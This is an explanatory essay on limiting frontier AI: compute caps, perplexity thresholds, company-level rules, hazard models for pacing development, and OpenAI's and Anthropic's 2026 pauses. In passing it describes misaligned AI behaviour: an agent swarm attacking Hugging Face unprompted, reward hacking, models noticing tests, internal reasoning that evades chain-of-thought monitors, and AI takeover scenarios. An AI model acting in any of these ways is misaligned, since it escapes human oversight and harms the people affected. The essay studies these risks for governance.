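A model trained with more compute is usually more capable if developers change nothing else, but they nearly always change other things too. In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released a few months earlier. A compute cap set between the two would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more capable.

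Reinforcement learning is part of the explanation. In this form of post-training, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts, which can teach the model to reason through a difficult problem before answering. A cap on total training compute counts this stage, but a developer can make a model more capable without increasing the total by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The MIRI draft's separate limit on post-training restricts this shift.

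Users can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, and a cap on training doesn't cover this inference-time compute. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A chain of reasoning 100,000 tokens long takes 2 × 10^16 operations, or one fifty-millionth of a training run at the MIRI ceiling. A thousand such chains on the same problem would still use very little compute compared with training. Extra reasoning can't give a model every ability it lacks, but a regulator who tests only quick answers will underestimate what it can do. Aguirre's limit on running models partly addresses this, though 100,000 chips leave room for a great deal of reasoning.

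Distributed training weakens the rule on where people may keep chips. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, so developers put them close together with fast connections. With newer methods such as DiLoCo, groups of chips work separately for many steps before combining results, which makes ordinary internet connections more practical. Suppose 100 unmonitored sites each held 16 H100s, the most the MIRI draft allows. If they could train a model together without losing speed, they would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks, using about $50 million of chips. A larger run would still be illegal, but no single site would have enough chips to attract an inspector's attention.

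### How much compute a new method needs

A compute cap might also slow the discovery of better methods, because researchers need compute to test them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, investigated how much they need. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He chose methods used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the three earlier models they built on, to avoid counting ideas that were popular only among academics.

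For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations (FLOP) that the researchers had used to train every model in the original paper, including versions with a feature removed to test its effect. He also recorded their hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that their chips could perform. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in 2017, on one machine with eight chips. When a paper didn't give enough detail, Barnett sometimes got the figures from its authors, but some are still missing.

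Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Many of these were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so the researchers didn't have to train a model to know that the results would be identical. But they needed enough chips to test the method at scale. Developing ZeRO, a way to spread a model's training across many chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s but almost no operations.

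Barnett then counted how many innovations various caps would have ruled out. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American restrictions on chip exports are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

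But new methods are becoming more expensive to develop. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware capacity used about 2.1-fold, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. If these trends continue, the median such innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. The MIRI ceiling might have less effect than this suggests, because it applies to each run, whereas his figures add up all the runs in a paper.

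Several limitations that Barnett describes suggest a cap would have stopped more than half of the innovations. He counted only published experiments, which leaves out failures and early attempts that may have used a great deal of compute. He also left out the earlier research behind each innovation and the later work that showed it still helped in larger models. But the estimate could also be too high, because the researchers he studied had plenty of compute. Under a cap, they would probably have run smaller experiments, abandoned bad ideas sooner and looked for methods that needed less compute.

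His sample also leaves out post-training and the methods that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep secret. Researchers who disclose their hardware may not be typical, and developers tend to cite their own colleagues. For example, DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations he listed for DeepSeek-V3.

Counting innovations also gives each one equal weight. If the half that needed more compute brought most of the progress, a strict cap would have slowed AI much more than the count suggests. Barnett proposes measuring the value of each innovation in future work. His study is good evidence that researchers can keep finding better methods under a compute cap, but weaker evidence about how fast those methods would improve the models.

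### How quickly a cap wears out

As training methods improve, developers can train more capable models without exceeding a compute cap. Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP takes effect after a developer has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for the largest runs of 2025. The largest legal run would then use 1/500 as much compute. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a run at the cap will match the earlier model after ln 500 / ln g years.

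| Growth in efficiency per year | Years to match a run 500 times larger | Years to match a run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The last column is for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with less, so a training run at the cap might match them even sooner.

Published estimates of efficiency growth range over all four rows, mainly because researchers measured different things. The threefold figure, which Barnett cites from Ho and colleagues (2024), is based on how well models predict text, so it mostly reflects pretraining. Estimates based on tests of skill also include gains from post-training and better data, and are generally higher. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, the lead author of the MIRI draft,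 defended the highest figure by looking at how much less compute later developers needed to match a capability that already existed. Such developers can copy published methods and train their models on the answers of larger ones.

Growth would probably be slower under a worldwide cap. Developers could still learn from existing large models, but nobody would be training new ones. They would also have less compute for experiments. Some of the measured growth may not be real, because developers can prepare a model for well-known tests without making it equally good at other tasks. But even threefold growth would undo the cap in the example within six years, and Scher and colleagues expect that solving the safety problems could take decades.

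A short emergency cut in compute is less vulnerable to improvements in methods. If methods become three times as efficient each year, they would take 2.1 years to make up for a 90% cut, which is longer than Buterin wants the cut to last. If they become 16 times as efficient each year, they would take only about ten months.

Governments could instead lower a permanent cap as methods improved. To keep the capability of the largest legal model constant at threefold growth a year, they would have to reduce a cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years. At 16-fold growth a year, they would have to reduce it to about 4 × 10^21 after two years. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of that size in less than a week, so people could do dangerous training on hardware that the MIRI draft allows them to keep without monitoring.

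For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances frontier AI or makes the treaty harder to verify. The Barnett study shows why they think this is necessary and why it would be difficult. An inspector can look for a large data centre's electricity consumption, but a researcher testing an idea on eight chips is much harder to notice. The draft treaty therefore relies on measures such as interviews and whistleblowers. The restrictions would also prevent some useful research, which Scher and colleagues accept because they think the alternative could be human extinction.

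### Capping capability instead

A cap on capability itself would remain effective as methods improved, provided that someone could measure capability reliably. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models' capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He also proposed that they promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

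A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Let p_i be the probability it gave to the token that actually came at position i in a test text of N tokens. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is −(1/N) Σ ln p_i, and the perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower scores are better on both measures. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half every time has a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69.

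OpenAI measures this after pretraining, on data the models did not see in training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with different scores. The middle column of this table converts each score into the typical probability the model gave to the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities that OpenAI saw or expects |
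|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | New abilities of an unknown kind |

Pachocki pointed out that nobody could easily have known in advance which abilities would appear at which scores. He also warned that OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities that appear next. This uncertainty makes it hard to choose a limit that is low enough. A regulator can precisely measure a small improvement in prediction without knowing whether it will help a model write better code or help someone build a weapon.

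He did not name a first limit or a date for it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. His example of a condition for passing a limit was the invention of a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If developers kept the promise, this would be a conditional cap, and the length of the delay would depend on safety research.

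On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that people might be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding, even if its goals perfectly matched theirs. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold, and they thought the first threshold should focus on whether people could still monitor the model. They described perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the closest available approximation to a model's IQ, but it doesn't show how far a model is ahead of people. They gave no figure for the gap they would allow.

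Perplexity has an important advantage over compute as a measure to cap. A better pretraining method lowers perplexity just as additional chips would, so developers can't use such a method to get around the limit. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who preferred perplexity to compute for this reason. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of compute.

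### What perplexity misses

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's scores, but objected that perplexity does not capture anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. He compared the scores of several OpenAI models with their results on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of capability. The figures in this table come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

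| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical perplexity, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Those scores come from Anthropic's own index, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but thezvi noticed a similar problem in OpenAI's data. Perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models improved greatly through post-training and reasoning.

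Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness. Mint's *Explained* gives three others from his post: developers use different test data, the score doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve. Text is never perfectly predictable, so the score can't fall to zero. If the lowest possible score were 0.6, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error, and a fall half that size, from 0.7 to 0.65, would then remove half of what was left. Equal steps in perplexity could therefore correspond to larger and larger jumps in ability.

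Kaplan also worried that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. A model may learn to maximise a badly designed reward instead of doing the task properly. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larger pretrained models also did better on its automated tests for misaligned behaviour, in which a lower score is better. The average score fell from 3.19 for its small model Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan noted that more capable models are also more likely to realise they are being tested, so some of the improvement may not be genuine.

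Perplexity is an incomplete measure of capability, but there is still some reason to limit it. draganover (2026) argued in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan agreed that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally. If the main danger is a model whose reasoning nobody can read, perplexity may track that danger more closely than it tracks overall capability. It would then make more sense as one of several limits than as a general measure of intelligence.

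### Who could check the scores

OpenAI took its test data from its internal codebase, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Keeping the data private prevents models from learning it in training, but also prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement. Thezvi reports that OpenAI described the amount of data as small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of its published curve might result from how OpenAI measured it.

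Companies can compare scores if they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested one of its own models on the same data and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, which it could compare directly with OpenAI's scores because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. But Microsoft's AI chief has warned that scores from different laboratories usually aren't comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

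Suppose two models predict a one-million-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 200,000. If the first model divides the file into 250,000 tokens and the second divides it into 200,000 longer tokens, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0, even though the models are equally good. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes, as Microsoft suggests, gives both models the same score. Inspectors would still need test data that no developer had seen and access to each model as it was before post-training.

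A developer trying to cheat a cap would want its model to look worse than it is. Companies normally exaggerate their results, and secret test questions are a good defence against that. But Kaplan thinks developers could easily adjust their training to raise the loss without making the model any weaker. Secret data wouldn't prevent this, because a model can predict all text slightly worse without losing the abilities that matter. To detect it, an inspector would have to examine the training itself.

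Alongside perplexity, Kaplan would measure the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He intends these measures to support the limit on the rate of progress that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. A company would find it harder to falsify all of them than just one. But it could deliberately do badly on most of them, and someone would still have to decide which result should stop development.

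### Limits on companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that regulation should focus on the companies that make AI models rather than on the models themselves. They think training compute is a poor guide to which models need oversight, particularly now that so much capability comes from post-training and inference. They also think many risks depend on a company's conduct, such as how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally before release. They suggest regulating companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year.

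This spending trigger would keep covering the leading companies however they improved their models, as long as frontier research remained expensive. It would miss a small company that reached a dangerous capability cheaply, and more companies will be able to do so as efficiency grows. For harms that a single failure can cause, these companies matter as much as the leaders. The trigger is also only a reporting threshold unless the rules it activates can stop a company from doing something dangerous.

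Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the total compute that a company uses to improve AI capabilities. The company then couldn't avoid the limit by splitting one large run into many small ones or by moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It could still use its remaining compute for safety research and for giving outsiders access to its models. Because companies would try to relabel their capabilities work, Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless activities as capabilities work than let real capabilities work escape the limit. If inspectors found the safety and product exemptions too difficult to judge, the exemptions could be removed.

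They pay little attention to activities that use very little compute, because these hardly affect the total. But a quarter of the innovations in Barnett's study took negligible compute to develop. A company under this cap could keep finding such methods, although it would have less compute to train new models with them.

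## Limits on how fast AI capability advances

A speed limit delays advances in AI capability but doesn't cap how far they can go. Supporters expect researchers to use the extra time to make AI safer. But a slower pace also exposes people for longer to models that are already dangerous, so it can raise or lower the total risk. The effect depends mainly on how fast safety research progresses, which nobody has measured.

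### The hazard equation

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes this trade-off with an equation. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and its monthly hazard is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the most advanced model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The state hazard, h(F), is the monthly danger from such a model existing.

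The next term, k(F), is the danger of each unit of capability gained. Multiplying it by dF/dt, the speed of progress, gives the step hazard per month. Halving the speed halves the monthly step hazard but doubles the number of months needed to reach a given capability, so the total stays the same if nobody learns anything on the way.

S is the stock of safety knowledge, such as ways to test models or see what happens inside them. Gan measures it by how much it reduces hazard, so each additional 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves both kinds of hazard at every later level of capability. This assumes that what researchers learn from today's models still works on much stronger ones.

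Adding up the hazard over all the months gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

### A simplified case

Suppose the state hazard is always 0.02 a month, k is always 0.5, and capability rises evenly from 0 to 1. Safety knowledge grows by 0.086 a month, so each month of research removes about 8% of all the hazard still to come. If development takes T months, the cumulative hazard is

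H = (0.02 + 0.5/T) × (1 − e^(−0.086T)) / 0.086

The table compares 18 months of development with 36.

| | 18 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| **With safety learning** | | |
| Total state hazard | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| Total step hazard | 0.254 | 0.154 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 35% | 31% |
| **Without safety learning** | | |
| Total state hazard | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Total step hazard | 0.50 | 0.50 |
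| Probability of catastrophe | 58% | 70% |

The slower path is a little safer if researchers learn. The extra months add some state hazard, but developers take most of the steps knowing more about how to take them safely. Without any learning, the extra months only add danger. The two speeds are equally risky when knowledge grows by about 0.05 a month, with each month's growth removing a little under 5% of later hazard. If knowledge grows more slowly than that, doubling the time makes a catastrophe more likely.

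Even with learning, slowing down has diminishing returns in this example. The probability never falls below about 21%, however long development takes, because the early models are dangerous while researchers are still learning how to control them.

The example is unfavorable to slow development because it assumes that keeping the weakest model is as dangerous as keeping the strongest. If the state hazard instead rose evenly from 0 to 0.04 a month, doubling the time would also reduce the total state hazard, from 0.138 to 0.122. People would spend more of the additional months with weak models, and the strong ones would arrive after more safety research.

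### Gan's scenario

The learning rate of 0.086 comes from Gan's larger scenario, which he based on an example in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group supposed that, at full speed, 18 months would pass between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A system of independent risk assessments might reduce that chance to about 40%.

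Gan interpreted the improvement from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, then calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. The resulting figure, 0.086, is therefore not evidence that safety research is that productive. Gan says his inputs are judgements, not estimates. He also assumed that half the danger at full speed is state hazard, and that the danger ends when AI reaches the top of the scale.

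Other forecasters put the risk much lower. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10%, and a group of forecasters who gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The starting number depends a lot on whom one asks, although these figures don't directly contradict the 75% because they cover different periods and outcomes.

In the scenario, progress accelerates because each model speeds up the research behind the next. Capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only three more to reach the top. Three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. A month at the final hazard level would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe.

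Slowing down is also hard. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that if companies halved the share of compute they spend on making models more capable, from 50% to 25%, the period would last 22.1 months instead of 18. One reason is that research speed depends only on the square root of compute, so half the compute still gives 71% of the speed. That alone would lengthen the period to about 25 months. The increase is smaller because the companies' total compute doubles every six months, so a company that falls behind schedule has more chips for each later stage. To make the period last 30 months, companies would have to cut that share to 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

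### Limiting the danger instead of the pace

A government could instead cap the risk directly and let companies advance as fast as they like while they stay under the cap. The AI Futures Project considers this the best approach if regulators can do it well. Independent assessors with extensive access to each company would estimate its risk, which the company would have to keep below, for example, 1% a month. The project points out that this is still an enormous risk. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

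Such a ceiling limits the danger but doesn't set the length of the delay. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety research, merely keeping the final model in existence would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to gain 4.05 units of knowledge (the logarithm of 57) before anyone could have such a model. If a company devoted all its compute to safety, they would gain at most 0.236 units a month, so this would take at least 17.2 months.

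If safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, it would take at least 34.4 months. Governments might not wait that long, particularly if a rival country were catching up. Gan allows 12 months of delay on top of the original 18, for a total of 30. A regulator can promise both the ceiling and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed, and probably somewhat more, since the company also needs compute to develop the models.

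A company could keep both promises by doing only safety research for the first year. Its compute would quadruple in that time, so it could then follow the full-speed schedule with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety research. Even if safety research were only 69% as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 8%. But customers would receive no service for 30 months. No company would choose that, and a government would find it hard to impose.

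### The argument for going faster

As *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) summarises it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) argue that faster development can lower cumulative risk when staying at the same level of capability isn't safe. In the hazard equation without safety research, the total state hazard depends on how long people spend at each level of capability, so doubling the speed halves it, while the total step hazard doesn't change. In the simplified case without learning, finishing in 18 months instead of 36 reduces the chance of catastrophe from 70% to 58%.

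*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a 2020 model by Aschenbrenner in which economic growth can make each year more dangerous. But as people get richer, they care more about surviving to enjoy their wealth, so they eventually spend much more on safety. Faster growth could get them to that point sooner, with fewer dangerous years in total.

This argument works only if there is a safe state to reach. If the most capable AI is also the most dangerous, and remains so, reaching it sooner means more years at the highest risk. Gan avoids this problem by assuming that the danger ends once AI reaches the highest level of capability, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. That assumption favours speed, yet slowing down still helps in his scenario because the researchers learn so much.

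The two sides also differ over where safety knowledge comes from. In Gan's scenario, it grows with time, so a delay produces more of it. If researchers could instead learn only by building and studying more capable models, they would know the same amount at each level of capability however long they took to reach it. Slowing down would then always increase the risk, because it would add state hazard without adding safety knowledge.

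Some dangerous behaviour appears only in stronger models, but researchers probably still have a lot to learn from existing ones. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If he is right, developers could pause for a while without running out of useful safety research. A pause of several decades would be harder to justify on those grounds.

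Faster progress might also end dangers unrelated to AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that superintelligent AI could reduce most other risks of human extinction, including those from synthetic biology. Delaying it therefore tends to lower the total risk only if AI is dangerous compared with those other threats. In the simplified case with learning, taking 18 more months reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.061. Other threats would outweigh this gain if they added more than about 0.34% to the hazard each month (4% a year) and AI would have removed them. Few people think other threats are that dangerous, but the gain from slowing down is also small in this example.

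### An early pause or a late slowdown

The AI Futures Project treats a simple pause mainly as a stopgap. It would rather save most of the slowdown for the later, more dangerous stages, when a mistake could do more harm and more capable AI could help with safety research. It criticises fixed limits on research compute because most of the delay they add comes while AI is still relatively weak. A risk ceiling would avoid this problem, since in Gan's scenario it would not slow anyone for the first 13 months.

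But with Gan's numbers, it is better to pause early. A year's pause at the start adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the first model isn't very dangerous, and it reduces all the later hazard by 64%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%. If the company paused for a year at the halfway point instead, and researchers learned at the same rate, the chance would fall only to about 67%. The company would already have faced a quarter of the original hazard, and keeping a more capable model for another year would add about 0.4 to the cumulative hazard.

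The late pause would do as well as the early one only if safety research during it were about four times as productive. That is conceivable, since in the same scenario AI has made capability research about three times as productive by then. Early knowledge may also become outdated. A method for reading a weak model's reasoning is of little use if stronger models reason differently. The case for slowing down late therefore depends on how much AI can help with safety research and whether people can trust its help.

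A simple pause can also make later progress faster. Gan's figure of 40% is based on compute staying constant during the pause. If compute kept doubling every six months, the company would have four times as much when it resumed work. At its usual research share, it would then finish in about 11 months instead of 18, so the year's pause would delay the final model by only about five months. The chance of catastrophe would fall to about 52%.

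The AI Futures Project worries about the same effect in an international agreement. Countries could accumulate compute without using it to improve AI, then advance very quickly if the agreement collapsed. A company could also prepare training data during a pause and use it afterwards. These problems are a reason to restrict research for some time after a pause ends, as in Gan's schedule with the smaller research share.

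The project's members agree that developers should slow down sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether a sharp slowdown would already be worthwhile, but they all want governments to practise with moderate limits now. By the time a government has proof that AI has reached the dangerous stage, AI might already have passed it.

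### The July letter and Amodei's essays

In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, according to Semafor's *anthropic calls for ai development slowdown to ensure safety*. It was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warned that if AI could fully build its own successors, people might be more likely to lose control of it.

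More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July. According to the AI Futures Project, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not specify how fast that development should go.

Amodei went further in September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to get better at alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend. At the learning rate in Gan's scenario, one more year would cut later hazard by 64% and two years by 87%. Amodei gave no such figures, and his estimate also depends on the learning rate, which is unknown.

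He gave two main reasons for acting now, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). AI systems across the industry had begun to help build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. He thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months.

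Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that democracies then negotiate with authoritarian governments. The last step could include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compared it to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and thought it was barely achievable. Anthropic committed only to accepting the evaluators.

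In the second part of the essay, published on 30 November, he described how a speed limit could work within one country. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models. An expert agency could extend the wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company could still use the model for safety work in the meantime. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) explains that the wait would give human researchers time to examine a new model before it influenced its successor.

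A required wait between model generations would have little effect while companies take many months to develop each new model. But if AI could build a better successor in two weeks, there could be 26 generations in a year, each built with the help of the one before. A 60-day wait would reduce that to at most six, and a 90-day wait to at most four. The wait therefore slows development most when progress is fastest, which is when people have the least time to notice a problem.

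The rule would not produce Amodei's extra year by itself. The AI Futures Project suggested a similar rule with a nine-month wait. In Gan's scenario, delaying progress by a year would require a 21-month wait, while a constant three-month wait would extend the scenario's 18 months to only about 21 and a half. Companies could also keep using older models for research, and an inspector would have to decide whether a given use of the new model counted as safety work.

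Amodei's other proposals would give regulators more direct control by letting them block a company from training or using a model that lacked adequate safeguards for its capabilities. He didn't say how capable a model would have to be for this to apply. The speed limit would then be part of a system that could also stop development at particular points.

Anthropic's CEO wants developers to slow down during what he calls the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", but he opposes a general pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop advanced AI first. US Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down isn't enough, and that AI too powerful for people to control should be illegal.

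Another critic, thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Without an answer, it is hard to tell whether Amodei mainly objects to pausing alone or to pausing at all. Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic comes to believe it can't build AI safely, but he hasn't explained what evidence would convince him, and thezvi doubts that the company would recognise the problem in time.

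### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

OpenAI slowed down after the Hugging Face attack. In August, Axios reported that the company had paused, for two weeks, reinforcement-learning training meant for the deployment of its latest models. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. In late September, the Associated Press reported another pause in training its latest models, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards. By late November, OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

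Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't ready. Smaller research projects continued. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying no security incident prompted the delay. The company also began testing a 14-day version of his waiting period, during which it may use a new frontier model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable.

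Neither company completely stopped selling or improving its products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, shortly before announcing the delay. According to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, both companies said they wanted to slow down, not stop. The pauses therefore affected particular stages of development and did not stop all capability gains.

Anthropic has described some of what it did with the time. It moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News reported. It also restricted access to the computers that run its most sensitive models and reviewed its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks. Diario TI adds that it found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

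Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when it is ready to resume. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The critic accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that this doesn't confirm the dates.

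Evaluators inside the company could check such claims if they had enough access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised them access similar to an employee's, but thezvi reports that the companies have not fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. A company could more easily get around a legal waiting period if evaluators couldn't see which models it used for its research.

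Moving staff and fixing security flaws plausibly reduced the danger, but we don't know by how much. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. If his scenario's learning rate applied, six weeks of research before any further advance would remove about 12% of the hazard still to come. The actual benefit could easily be smaller, since some of Anthropic's capability research continued, or larger, if the fixes kept someone from stealing a dangerous model.

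## Limits on how fast a system is rolled out

After training a model, a developer has to decide who may use it and how soon. A limit on deployment speed slows the release but leaves the developer free to build models. It can restrict the number of users, what they may use the system for, or access to its most dangerous abilities.

The simplest benefit of a slow rollout is that it exposes fewer people to a fault before anyone notices it. If a fault goes unnoticed for four weeks, a company that gives its product to 100 million people on the first day exposes all of them, while one that adds a million users a week exposes about four million. Software companies often stagger updates for this reason, but CrowdStrike did not stagger the faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers in 2024.

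Early use also produces information, and a delay gives other people time to prepare defences. The value of both depends on how people learn that a technology is dangerous. Economists have built several models of this learning and reached opposite conclusions about how fast to roll out a technology.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Suppose a new technology has an 80% chance of being beneficial and a 20% chance of being harmful. At full scale, society gains 1 unit a year if it is beneficial and loses 3 units a year if it is harmful. Society can release it to everyone at once, try it on 10% of people for a year, or wait a year before deciding. This table gives the expected total over two years for each option. It assumes that any source people can learn from shows them the truth by the end of the first year.

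| | Release at once | 10% trial | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, people learn only from use | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Irreversible, people learn as time passes | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Reversible, people learn only from use | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

If nobody can undo a release, a trial is much better than releasing the technology to everyone immediately. Waiting is slightly better than a trial if time alone reveals the danger, but it is the worst of the three if people can learn about the danger only from use. If society can withdraw the technology at any time, immediate release to everyone is best, because society would suffer at most a year of harm.

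In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model industries that each choose when to switch to a new technology, which improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. After a disaster, some industries can't switch back. News about the danger arrives at the same rate however many industries have switched, so each year without bad news makes a disaster seem less likely.

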